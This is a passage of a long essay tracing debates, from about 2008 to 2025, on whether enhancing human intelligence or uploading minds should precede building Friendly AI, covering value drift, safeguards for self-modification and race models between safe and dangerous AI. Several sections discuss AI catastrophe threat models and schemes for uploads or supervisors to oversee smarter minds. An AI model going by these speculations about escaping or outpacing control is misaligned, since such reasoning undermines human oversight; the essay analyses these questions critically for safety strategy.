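Yudkowsky's other evidence was psychosis. Drugs, brain tumours and lack of sleep can all cause it, and the main hypotheses he found were too much dopamine in one place or too little glutamate in another. He concluded that a "gentle little neurotransmitter imbalance" can drive a person mad, one so subtle that years of brain scans had not identified it. Psychosis does show that a brain can fail badly without obvious damage, although most people who miss a night's sleep stay sane. But researchers may fail to find a cause for many reasons, so their failure does not show that the cause is small.

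One reader objected that biologists regard robustness as a basic feature of living systems, which are generally not so sensitive to the exact concentrations of their chemicals. The reader added that a system that withstands accidental changes will also resist deliberate ones. If so, enhancement is less dangerous than Yudkowsky feared, but harder to achieve.

### One change after another

Yudkowsky worried most about a long series of upgrades. Even if the first one works, he asked, will the second and the third, and will they all work together? By the sixth, the earlier changes may have used up whatever tolerance the brain had. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every change has a 5 per cent chance of doing serious harm. A person then gets through six of them unharmed with probability 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. If the risk instead rises by five percentage points each time, the probability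 is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.70 ≈ 0.31.

Nobody knows which pattern is closer to the truth, or whether the risk might fall. A reader suggested enlarging the frontal cortex slightly, giving the brain a few years to adapt, and then enlarging it again. The idea is reasonable, since people sometimes recover remarkably well from brain damage, but the brain may adapt quite differently to added tissue than to an injury.

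Another reader pointed out that parents could combine gene variants already associated with high intelligence. Much of Yudkowsky's argument doesn't apply to this approach, because healthy people carry those variants and evolution has already tested them in people with ordinary brains, though it hasn't tested hundreds of them together in one person.

Yudkowsky thought a Friendly AI, unlike unaided people, could change one thing in a mind while adjusting the five things that depend on it and the twenty that depend on those. It would also make changes gradually, because he thought making someone a hundred times smarter in one step would amount to erasing them and putting another person in their place. He supposed the AI could make a billion upgrades to its own code, with a guarantee that each was correct.

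A reader replied that the halting theorem rules out such guarantees, but the theorem limits only what anyone can prove about computer programs in general, and programmers can choose to work only with programs they understand. A later comment raised a more serious doubt. Someone might prove that a bigger memory works exactly as designed without knowing whether it would improve the whole AI in an unpredictable world. Yudkowsky makes the same argument about the brain, and a clean design reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

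### Goals that shift a little at a time

Besides madness, which other people can usually see, Yudkowsky feared value drift too gradual for the enhanced person to notice. He expected upgrades to disturb the balance of a person's emotions, and their goals to shift with it.

Imagine a woman who gets a series of implants to improve her concentration, each of which also makes her slightly less distracted by other people's distress. When she asks herself after each operation whether it was a good idea, she sees that she is getting more done, and she feels no loss because the feelings that would have made her regret the change have faded. After ten operations she may be someone her original self would have refused to become, although none of them looked like a mistake at the time. Testing each change on a copy first, as den Otter had suggested, might not help, since Yudkowsky thought some kinds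 of insanity could "incubate for a while" before they showed.

Yudkowsky gave no example of an enhancement that had done this to anyone. The closest example came from a reader who had taken the antidepressant Lexapro. It improved the reader's energy and mood, but it also made the reader more stubborn and led to many pointless arguments. The reader suspected that a less introspective person would not have noticed the stubbornness. This is a single anecdote about temperament, not goals, but it fits the pattern of an obvious benefit with a side effect that is hard to notice in oneself.

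How bad the result could be is even more speculative. Yudkowsky expected a malfunctioning AI to kill everyone in most cases, whereas human upgrading might produce "insane gods" who would rule over people forever. Upgrading had the advantage that it might succeed by trial and error, while AI required precise knowledge from the start. He admitted he had not observed any of this.

### If people's values change anyway

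A reader who signed as Unknown thought the worry about goals was misplaced. People's goals shift gradually throughout their lives without any enhancement. People don't mind, and are usually pleased, because by their new standards their goals have improved. So, Unknown argued, they won't mind if upgrading changes their goals in the same way.

That last step is probably true, but a lack of regret is as poor a guide here as it is with wireheading. As another reader remarked, someone who deleted their own intelligence would not regret it, but that is no reason to do it. Not everyone welcomes ordinary change either. One reader worried that natural shifts in brain chemistry might alter their present values, and many people dread who they could become with dementia.

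The best reply on the thread was that ordinary changes of mind stay within limits. Few people turn into "full-blown psychotic sadists", and hardly any of those have godlike powers, so the fact that changing one's mind is usually harmless is a poor argument for experimenting with enhancement.

The first half of this reply relies on common observation, since nobody in the discussion had measured how much people's values change over a lifetime. Yudkowsky's account of the brain suggests why those changes might stay within a narrow range. Growing up changes what a person wants enormously, but all our ancestors did it, and it nearly always produces a recognisable human being. None of them went on to become something greater. This is an inference from how evolution works, and it would fail if human values turned out to be sturdier than the rest of the mind.

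The second half, about power, holds even if the range is narrow. A shopkeeper who grows slightly more callous over ten years does little harm, because other people can argue with him or shop elsewhere. The same change in someone nobody can resist could be a disaster. Unknown's objection is therefore much stronger for a modest enhancement, which leaves a person about as powerful as their neighbours, than for the kind Yudkowsky thought worth having.

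Some changes are hard to judge. One reader who replied to Unknown thought no one would choose to delete their empathy, but was less sure about someone who deleted their desire for company and withdrew from society. People do become hermits, and most of us would let them. But someone who becomes a hermit over twenty years has many chances to miss their friends and go back, which someone who edits their brain in an afternoon doesn't get.

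## Rules for changing one's own mind without an AI adviser

A person who changes slowly can turn back partway, and people who edit their own minds might keep that option by agreeing on rules first. If such rules worked, there would be much less reason to wait for a Friendly AI, because people could recover from their mistakes. The philosopher Suber (2002) considered several obvious safeguards in *Saving Machines From Themselves*. He was writing about intelligent machines that can rewrite their own code and have the moral standing of persons, but he expected humans to face the same questions once their tools were precise enough.

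### Precise tools and poor understanding

Suber thought people would learn to make precise changes to the brain long before they knew which changes to make, because manipulating the brain's parts is easier than understanding them. The danger is greatest during that gap. A machine that could edit its own code might soon work out how to enlarge its memory, but to make funnier jokes it would have to experiment on itself, which Suber considered about as hazardous as trial and error in brain surgery. A misplaced semicolon could leave it unable to understand or repair the damage.

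Neural networks suggest that someone could rewrite a mind precisely without understanding what the changes would do. Developers can set any number inside a network exactly, and often still can't predict how it will behave afterwards. A reader on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky started in 2009, argued instead that preferences are so complicated that anyone who could rewrite them precisely would already understand the effects.

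Suber mainly wanted to know whether other people may protect someone from this danger. Most people would stop a man from stepping onto a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe. Most would also let an 85-year-old with cancer refuse chemotherapy and die sooner. Both risk irreversible harm, but only the patient knows it. Someone who edits their own mind with precise tools but poor understanding falls between the two, because they know the change may harm them irreversibly but can't check whether it will.

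People who modify themselves with much cruder tools already raise the same question. On the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, Anders Sandberg described a woman who puts electronic implants into her own body and has ended up in hospital a few times. He asked whether right-thinking people ought to save her from herself or protect a valid form of self-expression. If an experimenter accepts some safeguards beforehand, other people may not have to choose between the two.

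### Five rules for safer experiments

When LessWrong readers discussed Suber's essay, one of them proposed these rules for changing oneself as safely as possible:

1. Make a change only if it is fully reversible.
2. Have someone or something else reverse every new change after a short time, fixed in advance.
3. After the reversal, carefully review the evidence, including memories and recorded conversations.
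4. Never make a change permanent, and keep a plan for undoing any that you accept for longer.
5. If copying a mind is possible, save earlier versions of yourself and let them veto new changes.

Until people can live as software, a rule that every change must be fully reversible would allow little except drugs and some implants. The rule would also protect only the experimenter. Suber pointed out that when a change wears off, the effects of what the person did to others remain. He suggested that a careful experimenter might try changes only when unable to hurt anyone, much as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before he listened to the sirens.

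Full reversal also makes the evidence harder to review. If technicians restore an uploaded woman from a saved copy, she remembers nothing of the trial and has to judge it from recordings. If she keeps her memories, the reversal is incomplete, and remembering perfect bliss might be enough to change what she wants. The recordings may also mislead her, because her changed self knew a review was coming and, if she wanted to exist again, had a reason to behave well until the trial was over.

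The automatic time limit is probably the best rule on the list. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Devil's Offers* (2008), a reader compared this kind of safeguard to the way Windows XP restores the old screen resolution after a few seconds, in case the user can't see the new one. But Windows lets the user keep the new setting by confirming it, and a person whose desires had changed would confirm the change. The automatic time limit avoids this problem because the change ends whatever the changed person thinks of it.

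Somebody still has to enforce the limit against a person who may by then be cleverer than the enforcer. The length of the trial is also hard to choose. A week is too short to reveal a slow effect. Ten years might be enough, but by then the changed person may have married, had children and built a life it would be cruel to take away.

A plan for undoing accepted changes becomes less reliable as the changes accumulate. If someone has made ten changes, each adjusted to fit the ones before it, removing the third may disrupt the seven that followed.

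The list's author saw that a changed self with bad goals could get around the saved selves by proposing one innocent-looking change after another and saving a new version each time, until the newer versions outvoted the older ones and could erase them. The author couldn't see how to distinguish this from coherent extrapolated volition, which is also supposed to change people permanently, but for the better. The obvious remedy is to give the oldest self a veto that newer selves can't outvote, but the author thought it seemed unethical to drag "a poor 20th century human" into the distant future as a safety device.

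That old self might also be a bad judge. The author had outgrown several sets of goals since infancy, when eating and physical comfort came first, and few adults would want their infant selves to have a veto. The author finally suggested that the best choice might be to let a Friendly AI, the adviser these rules were meant to replace, guide the changes while one original copy kept a veto.

### When the changed person wants to stay changed

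Many of these safeguards fail when a change alters the goals a person uses to judge it. In the comments on *Devil's Offers*, one reader expected people to test changes one at a time with a time limit, but saw that this breaks down if a change affects their goals. Judged by the new goals, the experiment has succeeded and going back would be a disaster. Yudkowsky worried about people who would try a modification for a while because they could "always go back". He thought they might ignore even a superintelligence that told them not to, since they would regard it as only a test.

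Suber considered whether others could restore such a person from a back-up. He thought restoring a machine would be permissible and compassionate if it had agreed to this in advance and clearly defined what would count as a botched change. If the change had left it incompetent, others might restore it for the same reason they sober up a friend before a wedding. But if it was competent and liked its new state, restoring it would override its own judgement. Suber compared this to "deprogramming" a Methodist who has become a Muslim, on the ground that the Methodist would never have agreed to convert.

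Suber called the gradual form of the problem, value drift through a series of voluntary steps, "desire surfing". A machine wants A and changes itself to get it, but a side effect makes it want B. It then changes itself to get B and comes to want C. In one of his examples, a machine sets out to become less narcissistic and ends up using violence to pursue its own goals. Others may stop that machine to protect themselves, but Suber concluded that they should not interfere when the surfer harms nobody else, because it consented to every step. Like the reader who signed as Unknown, he pointed out that people are often happy with how their goals have changed.

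Suber allowed an exception in a note. If the machine wants B only because it performed amateur surgery on itself while pursuing A, one could treat its later consent as based on mistake or coercion. This exception could cover almost every case he was worried about, since all self-surgery is amateur as long as people have precise tools but poor understanding. However, an illness or a marriage can also change what someone wants in ways they didn't foresee, and we don't usually think this invalidates their later choices. A fairer test might be whether the original person would have gone ahead if they had known about the side effect. This test gives some weight to the person who took the risk, but it doesn't settle how much weight the new person's wishes should have.

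### Signing away the right to refuse

People could try to solve this by agreeing beforehand that others may forcibly change them back. Suber mentioned a "living will" for this purpose, though he was unsure whether carrying it out would count as paternalism. Doing so would go against what the machine now wants and follow what it wanted when it was certainly competent.

Readers of *Devil's Offers* debated a stronger version, the "Werewolf Contract" from John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*. The signer appoints a guardian, who may use force to keep them away from addictions and harmful mental changes. James Miller defended these contracts, arguing that nobody can list every bad state of mind in advance, but a guardian can examine the one that has occurred. He added that in a very long life there will be some hour when a person's judgement is much worse than it is today, and that may be long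 enough to do terrible harm.

Yudkowsky asked what gives a past self the right to coerce a later one, and whether a Christian could sign a contract that let the Church convert them back if they lost their faith. He argued that if the law refused to enforce that contract, lawmakers would be relying on their own view of which states of mind are bad, and someone would ask why they didn't outlaw those states directly.

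The last step does not follow, because a law could limit how long such contracts last without judging anyone's beliefs. It might enforce a reversal at the end of a one-month trial but not thirty years later. Miller's argument is about temporary lapses, so it supports the short contract well but does much less to justify overruling someone who has held the same conviction for decades. Advance agreement is therefore easiest to defend for brief experiments, but value drift may take many years.

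People may also not want to bind themselves. Suber distinguished what someone wants from what they want to want. An alcoholic may crave a drink and also wish to be free of the craving. If alcoholics could edit their own minds, those whose wish was stronger might remove the craving, while those whose craving was stronger might remove the guilt. Self-modification helps whichever desire is already stronger, so the people who most need a guardian may be the least likely to appoint one.

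### Making dangerous changes difficult

In Wright's novel, superintelligences offer people almost any mental change they ask for. In *Devil's Offers*, Yudkowsky objected that giving people powers beyond their own doesn't always help them. He preferred a world in which anyone who wanted to edit their brain had to learn the neuroscience first. For the most dangerous changes, he suggested that a ruling superintelligence might ban textbooks, so that people had to make the discoveries themselves. He hoped that anyone smart enough to work out how to make such a change would also be smart enough to decide against it.

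In Yudkowsky's test, the AI withholds its help rather than vetoing the change. Without any AI, changing one's own mind is already difficult, at least until somebody starts selling the procedure. But difficulty is a crude filter, because a person could pass the test and still not understand what they were about to do. One reader pointed out that people who can't use textbooks have to repeat one another's mistakes. Another wrote that knowing how to make a change is easier than knowing how to debug it, which is close to Suber's worry about precise tools.

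A third reader suggested making people wait, perhaps by requiring them to deliberate for ten continuous hours without changing their decision. This would stop many impulsive decisions, but it wouldn't help someone who was still wrong after ten hours of calm thought.

### The protections that evolution provided

In 2009, in the comments on a fantasy story by Yudkowsky, some people doubted that anyone needed to edit the brain directly, since it already has a well-tested way of changing itself. One reader asked what someone should do if they worked out the following week how to upload a mind. Yudkowsky, still worried about madness, answered that they should on no account modify themselves. He said they could use the extra speed from uploading to work longer on Friendly AI, and perhaps try a few modifications on volunteers.

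He thought changing other people was only slightly less dangerous. Nick Tarleton's reason for preferring it was that the experimenter can stop if a volunteer goes mad before becoming very intelligent. Michael Vassar was more hopeful. He guessed that a supervisor could control friendly volunteers who were 50 IQ points smarter, or even 70, if the supervisor could inspect and alter their minds. He cited General Leslie Groves, who mostly kept control of the Manhattan Project although dozens of its scientists were smarter than their supervisors. Another reader doubted that a complete record of someone's brain activity would show whether they intended to seize power or were only thinking about it.

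A commenter called pjeby found the whole discussion irritating. Human brains modify themselves all the time, pjeby wrote, using a system "debugged by millions of years of evolution", and pjeby asked why anyone should bypass its protections. Pjeby thought people needed a better idea of what to change, not "a bigger hammer", and compared them to someone who opens a computer with a screwdriver before ever trying the keyboard, then concludes that all modifications to computers are dangerous.

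Others replied that ordinary learning can't abolish physical pain or cure schizophrenia. An upload that wanted to multiply numbers on a standard processor instead of with simulated neurons would need somebody to alter the simulation itself. Yudkowsky wanted to redesign the brain so that a person could keep growing at 200 without being overloaded by old memories.

Pjeby answered that extra intelligence is little use to people who then act on the same biases faster and with more confidence. Pjeby suggested that people who insisted on altering the brain should start with a tool that showed them the beliefs and assumptions behind each decision as they made it. Such a tool would give a reviewer better evidence than the changed person's own account.

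One commenter suspected that pjeby was imagining someone with a brain-editing device and no theory of how to use it safely, while Yudkowsky was imagining someone who had waited long enough to develop the theory. That seems right, and pjeby's advice is good for the person with no theory. But our evolved protections don't reliably preserve anyone's values, and people can become fanatics without brain surgery. Learning is safer than surgery mainly because it is usually slow.

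### How small risks add up

The figures in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose each change carries a 1 per cent chance of a harmful shift that the person doesn't notice. The chance of at least one such shift in 50 changes is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395,

or about 40 per cent. If a check catches four in five of these shifts in time to reverse them, the risk per change falls to 0.2 per cent, and the total becomes

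1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.095,

or about 10 per cent.

This assumes that the check works equally well for every change. If people check themselves, the changes may also damage the judgement they check with. Suppose the share of harmful shifts they catch falls steadily from 80 per cent at the first change to zero at the fiftieth. The total risk then rises to about 26 per cent, and they may feel as sure of themselves as ever. Unmodified friends would avoid this problem for as long as they could still understand the person they were checking.

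Making fewer changes can reduce the total risk as much as checking each one. If each unchecked change carries a 1 per cent risk, ten of them carry a total risk of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent, the same as 50 changes with a good check. A person who wants a better memory and less anxiety can easily stop at ten, but someone who hopes to become superintelligent by small steps probably needs more.

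### Acting now or waiting ten years

A person can follow these rules now or wait for an adviser, and a second invented example shows what that choice depends on. A man can have an enhancement now that, by his present standards, would add the equivalent of 0.1 good years to each year of his life. If he waits ten years for a trustworthy AI, he loses 1 good year, but the AI's advice would cut the chance of serious harm from 5 per cent to 1 per cent.

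If the harm would take 40 good years from him, the advice saves 0.04 × 40 = 1.6 good years on average, and waiting leaves him 0.6 good years better off. If he could undo the harm and lose only 5 good years in total, the advice saves 0.04 × 5 = 0.2, and waiting leaves him 0.8 worse off. Waiting and going ahead are equally good when he would lose 25 good years to the harm.

The lower figure applies only if he actually goes back. Suppose there is a chance *r* that the harm leaves him unwilling to, and that nobody forces him. The average cost of the harm is then

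5 + 35*r*,

which passes 25 when *r* is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. A change that he could technically undo may therefore still be worth postponing if it is likely to alter what he wants. An enforceable time limit could tip the balance towards acting now.

The adviser might also never arrive. Let *q* be the chance that it is available after ten years, and suppose he goes ahead without it if it is not. With the 40-year harm, waiting gains him 1.6*q* − 1 good years on average, which is positive only if *q* is above 62.5 per cent. If he keeps waiting after the ten years instead of going ahead, he loses another 0.1 good years each year. With the harm that he can and will undo, waiting leaves him worse off on average even if the adviser is certain to come.

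Ten years of ordinary research might also reduce the risk. If trials on other people cut it to 2 per cent, waiting would save 0.03 × 40 = 1.2 good years without any AI, and the AI's advice would add only 0.4. He would then have a good reason to wait, but mostly for the research rather than the AI. The trials would, however, need volunteers to accept the risk that he had avoided.

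## 2011–2014: Would smarter people make Friendly AI more likely

Anyone who postpones a change until a Friendly AI can advise on it is relying on unenhanced people to build that AI. If they can't, someone will have to accept enhancement without its advice before it can be built. Samantha Atkins had doubted in 2000 that unenhanced people were bright enough, but the arguments of the next decade were mostly about whether enhancement was safe, quick and powerful. From 2011, several writers on LessWrong took up Atkins's doubt.

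### Wei Dai's threshold

Wei Dai, a programmer known for work on cryptography, made the fullest early case that smarter people would make Friendly AI more likely in *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011). Dai assumed that humanity will eventually need a Friendly superintelligence, whether people write it from scratch or reach it by improving human minds. Building one must require some minimum level of intelligence. Dai thought people were "at best just barely smart enough" to build an unFriendly superintelligence, and that it would be surprising if the minimum for a Friendly one were the same. If building a Friendly one takes ten people with an IQ of 200, there is little point in starting before they exist.

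Dai's alternative was to produce more geniuses by cloning or embryo selection, and to try to delay all significant AI work until they had grown up. Drugs, brain surgery or uploading might replace the cloning or selection. The delay was only one part of Dai's plan, but it became the main point of debate after 2023. Dai also thought that if enhancement ended in disaster, human values would probably still partly shape the future. That is reassuring only if the surviving values are decent, and Yudkowsky had feared "insane gods" because those values might not be.

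Dai expected the risk of accidentally building a dangerous AI to rise and then fall as the builders' intelligence increases. People of low intelligence can't build any AI, and brilliant people can build a safe one, so the risk peaks somewhere in between. This counts against small enhancements. If people are only just able to build a dangerous AI, a modest gain in intelligence takes them closer to the peak. To reduce the risk, an enhancement would have to be large enough to take researchers past the peak.

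A reader objected that people build things with knowledge as well as intelligence, and knowledge accumulates. Humans invented windmills and later space shuttles without the species becoming smarter in between. Dai answered that only about the next hundred years mattered, because by then enhancement or uploading would probably have arrived without any special effort. That limit is reasonable, but it changes the threshold from what ordinary people could ever do to what they can do before somebody builds a dangerous AI.

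### Could work on Friendly AI do harm

Yudkowsky had written that working on Friendly AI did no harm if AI was far harder than enhancement. In a comment beneath the post, Dai described a case in which it would do harm. If dangerous AI is about as hard as enhancement and Friendly AI is much harder, work on Friendly AI takes people and money away from enhancement and may also bring dangerous AI closer. Dai thought a Friendly AI project would spur competitors, leak ideas to them, and perhaps build a dangerous AI by mistake. Its members would also find it awkward to campaign against AI while building one.

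Suppose dangerous AI and enhancement are both thirty years away, and Friendly AI is eighty years away. People who spend the thirty years on Friendly AI will still be fifty years short when dangerous AI arrives. If they instead bring enhancement forward to year 25, the enhanced researchers will have five years to do eighty years' work. They would need to be sixteen times as productive as ordinary people, or able to delay dangerous AI. Dai's case against working on Friendly AI is therefore stronger than the case for replacing it with work on enhancement, unless dangerous AI is also delayed.

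Dai had another reason to prefer betting on enhancement. Friendly AI is at least as hard as AI in general, so any discovery that makes AI easy helps the dangerous kind at least as much. The difficulty of making people smarter isn't tied to the difficulty of AI in this way, so enhancement might turn out to be easier than AI.

Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, also thought a Friendly AI was unlikely but drew the opposite conclusion. He accepted that research on Friendly AI might raise the risk of disaster within any given number of years, but thought it lowered the risk of never getting a Friendly AI. He put that risk at about 95 per cent if people did the research before uploading arrived and 97 per cent if they waited. With estimates this rough, a difference of two percentage points is weak evidence for either view.

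### A hundred thousand von Neumanns

In *Modest Superintelligences* (2012), Dai proposed a concrete version of the plan. A government would raise 100,000 clones with the ability of the mathematician John von Neumann and educate them from birth to work together. They would develop uploading, and ten billion uploaded von Neumanns, each thinking ten times as fast as a human, would then continue the work. The plan doesn't need an AI that rapidly improves itself. Dai estimated that the clones would cost around $100 billion, assuming $10 million each, but 100,000 clones at that price would cost $1 trillion.

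The clones would probably disappoint their sponsors because, as one reader pointed out, part of what made von Neumann exceptional was not in his genes. If he was one in a billion, he was about six standard deviations above average. If genes account for half of the variation between people, the typical clone would be three standard deviations above average, which is one in 740, or an IQ of about 145. About one of the 100,000 clones would match him. If genes account for 80 per cent, the typical clone would have an IQ of about 172, and about 365 would match him. Another reader thought von Neumann's family background would raise these figures, and Dai asked whether the best schooling money can buy would also raise them.

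Another reader noted that nobody could clone a human then, and that attempts would produce many miscarriages and damaged children. The same reader estimated that choosing the best of six embryos would add only 8 to 12 IQ points, even with nearly perfect knowledge of the relevant genes. Either method also takes a generation. The oldest children of a programme that began in 2011 would be about fourteen today.

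A commenter on Dai's 2011 post called motivating super-smart people to reduce AI risk "itself an alignment problem", since they might decide to speed AI up. Dai expected smarter people to see the danger more clearly and to be less tempted to skip the safety work. But his plan relied on indoctrinating the clones from birth, which suggests he was not entirely confident of this.

### Which kind of AI gains more

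In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), described his own doubts. He guessed that people with IQs of 130 to 170 could work out Friendly AI in 50 to 150 years, provided they worked on the right problems and were not racing against work on the easier problem of dangerous AI. If they failed, he thought it would be because they lacked rationality and philosophical skill, and he wasn't convinced that these keep improving with IQ above about 140. He had met too many very intelligent people with what he considered terrible ideas about what an AI should do.

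Muehlhauser worried most that a powerful enhancement would spread to everyone and speed up the whole economy, including AI. He leaned, "sadly", towards the view that slower growth gave the world a better chance. He thought Friendly AI researchers would find it very hard to keep the enhancement for themselves unless it had an awful drawback, such as a 10 per cent chance of cancer. Then a few committed altruists might use it while most AI researchers refused.

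So it isn't enough for enhancement to speed up work on safe AI. It has to speed up safe AI more than dangerous AI. Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that someone builds a Friendly AI and a 4 per cent chance that someone builds a dangerous one, and that whichever comes first decides the future. Friendly AI then wins with probability 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent. If enhancement multiplies the Friendly rate by *a* and the dangerous rate by *b*, the probability becomes

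*a*/(*a* + 4*b*),

which is above 20 per cent only when *a* is greater than *b*.

Enhancement might pass this test if dangerous AI depends mainly on computer chips, which smarter programmers can't supply, while Friendly AI depends on hard thinking. With *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, the chance of a good outcome rises to 27 per cent. Enhancement would fail if companies hired most of the enhanced people to build more capable machines, and safety work needed a kind of judgement that the enhancement didn't improve. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, the chance falls to 14 per cent, even though Friendly AI research goes twice as fast. If both rates double, the odds stay the same but the outcome arrives sooner, which helps slightly if people also face unrelated dangers such as nuclear war in the meantime.

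These figures assume that the enhanced people are already at work. If they need twenty years to grow up, there is a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) that neither kind of AI has arrived by then. In the favourable case, the overall chance of a good outcome therefore falls from 27 per cent to about 23. A twenty-year halt to all AI work would restore the full gain.

### Being right the first time

A reader told Muehlhauser that he was asking the wrong question and should ask how often a team that believes it has built a Friendly AI is correct, because the team may get only one attempt. The reader thought that ordinary people could probably succeed, but that enhanced people would be less likely to miss a vital detail and more likely to notice in time if something went wrong.

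This improves on the model of the race above because it counts a careful team's mistakes as part of the danger. Suppose the team has a 2 per cent chance each year of finishing a design it trusts, and is right half the time. It then accounts for the whole 1 per cent yearly chance of Friendly AI and for 1 percentage point of the 4 per cent yearly chance of dangerous AI, with everyone else accounting for the other 3. If enhancement makes the team right 80 per cent of the time but no faster, the yearly chance of Friendly AI rises to 1.6 per cent and that of dangerous AI falls to 3.4 per cent, so Friendly AI comes first 32 per cent of the time instead of 20. Doubling the team's speed without making it more reliable gives 29 per cent. Greater speed alone could never raise this figure above 50 per cent, because half of the team's trusted designs would still be wrong.

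The reader's point is good, and it makes Muehlhauser's doubt about rationality more important. An IQ test measures how well someone solves problems with known answers, but the team would need to recognise when its own favourite design was flawed, and nobody had shown that enhancement would help with that. An enhanced team that became more persuasive but no more self-critical might be more dangerous than the one it replaced.

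### Uploads before AI

In 1999, Den Otter had wanted uploading to come first so that he could take part. Later supporters of that order mostly wanted uploads to work as researchers. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon reported an informal poll from a 2009 workshop, in which the vast majority of participants thought uploads would make the arrival of other AI safer. She suggested three ways this could happen. People could use ordinary psychology to choose whom to upload and to design institutions for them. Many fast copies could keep watch over later, less human machines. Fast uploads would also supply far more thought per unit of computing power, which would favour careful theory over brute force in building AI.

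Uploads raise the same difficulty as clones. When Dai argued for waiting until uploads could do the research, a reader answered that people building dangerous AI would have uploads too, so both sides would gain thinking time. Dai replied that the race would at least be fairer, and that a group with a commanding lead in uploading would have no strong reason to rush into AI. His argument about the lead depends on the cautious group being the one that gets it.

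Participants at the Singularity Institute's 2011 workshop put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14 per cent if AI came before uploads. But they provisionally concluded that nobody should speed up uploading, because the technology would probably bring superintelligence sooner. Dai asked whether the same argument ruled out speeding up AI, and Muehlhauser agreed that it did.

Bostrom examined the upload route in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Katja Grace summarised for a reading group in *Superintelligence 27*. He feared that research on uploading would first produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's principles without copying any particular person. Such an AI could be as tangled as a brain but lack human compassion. Even successful uploading would only postpone the danger, because someone would probably later build a more powerful AI from scratch. People would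 then face two risky transitions instead of one, though uploads might handle the second better than unenhanced humans.

Invented numbers show how much depends on the neuromorphic problem. Let AI from scratch have a 50 per cent chance of going well if unenhanced people build it. If uploading goes well 90 per cent of the time, and uploads then build AI safely 60 per cent of the time, uploading first gives 0.9 × 0.6 = 54 per cent. But suppose that a push for uploading has a chance *n* of producing brain-like AI instead, which goes well 30 per cent of the time. The total is

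0.54(1 − *n*) + 0.30*n*,

which drops below 50 per cent once *n* passes one in six.

A supporter of uploading therefore needs to find research that helps uploads more than it helps brain-like AI. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed tiny probes that can record inside living synapses. Uploading requires accurate detail about one brain, while neuromorphic design requires a conceptual grasp of how brains work in general. Eth argued that the probes are close to essential for uploading, so developing them should favour uploads. But he also expected them to help neuroscience broadly, which makes their net effect hard to judge. The announcement of the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) mentions earlier, unresolved concerns that the neuroscience would advance AI without making it safer. By then some people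 were considering the strategy again, because many now expected AI sooner.

Eth also gave a reason to doubt that the uploads would be the thoughtful researchers people hoped for. While uploading was new, the public might insist on uploading unusually ethical people. If it became cheap, employers would copy whichever minds earned the most, and competition might push those minds to take less care over safety.

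### Improving people and AI in step

All these plans put one kind of mind ahead of the other, but Cortese (2014) proposed in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion* that neither should lead. He thought that the danger came from any one agent being far more intelligent than the rest, and that nobody could make a superintelligence predictable. He also objected to coherent extrapolated volition because he considered it dehumanizing to let any single mind decide humanity's fate.

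Cortese wanted a self-improving AI to treat human enhancement as part of its own upgrade. The AI would divide its progress into small steps. At each step it would devise a test to compare its intelligence with that of humans, work out how to raise humans to its next target level, and do so with drugs, implants or nanotechnology. It would improve itself only after that. He hoped this would remove the need to design goals that stay the same every time the AI rewrites itself.

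It seems to need exactly such a goal. An AI that rewrites itself a hundred times has to keep the rule about waiting for humans each time, and it has to go on caring whether they have really caught up. Equal intelligence also doesn't protect people if the AI designs their new minds, because it could make them agree with it while bringing them up to its level. Under Muehlhauser's post, one commenter had suggested an AI whose only task was to make humans smarter. Another had raised a related difficulty, that it would be easier to make someone much more intelligent while mangling their goals than while preserving them. This commenter thought that preserving them would take a technical definition of human goals, which is a large part of the Friendly AI problem.

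Cortese recognised that people would change more slowly than the AI. An AI can rewrite its own code, but a person whose brain changes too quickly may lose the sense of being the same person. He suggested gradually uploading human minds so that they would become software too. Until that was complete, the AI would spend most of its time waiting for people to adjust. If they needed five years for each step, ten steps would take fifty years, and a rival developer who improved only the AI could finish long before then.

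The scheme also has no obvious way to accommodate someone who doesn't want to change. If the AI waits for everyone, one refusal stops all progress. If it proceeds without the people who refuse, they end up living beside minds far beyond their own, which is the inequality Cortese set out to prevent.

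## 2023–2026: Human enhancement as an alternative to building superintelligence

By 2023 Yudkowsky wanted AI companies to wait while people were enhanced, whereas Cortese had wanted the AI itself to wait while people caught up with it. In 2008 Yudkowsky had declined to stop work on Friendly AI until enhanced people could take over, because a dangerous AI might arrive first. He still feared that in 2023, but he no longer expected unenhanced people to work out how to make AI friendly in time, so he wanted governments to hold back AI development.

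In March 2023 *Time* magazine published Eliezer Yudkowsky's call for a moratorium on training more powerful AI systems. In a podcast interview the next day, he said that researchers would not within a few years solve "alignment", now the usual name for the problem of giving an AI good goals. He said people on a saner planet would shut AI development down and use the time to make themselves smarter. He would have exempted AI built purely for biology and kept away from internet text.

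He listed enhancement among several desperate long shots, such as using brain scanners to teach people to notice when they were rationalising, and he doubted that genetically engineered children would arrive in time. He still thought that altering minds was dangerous, and warned that people bred to be nicer than any human had ever been would fall outside the range that human psychology had evolved to handle, and that strange things would happen to them. He thought upgrading uploads was dangerous too, though much less lethal than AI.

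So Yudkowsky kept at least some of his old fears about enhancement, but now thought AI was far more dangerous. He later wrote in an online comment that his message to humanity was "back off and augment". When a reader asked how augmented people would solve alignment, he replied that they could do it however they liked, once they no longer expected things to work that sometimes don't.

### The plan in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

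Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They make their case for enhancement in the book's online supplement, on a page titled *Why would making humans smarter help?*

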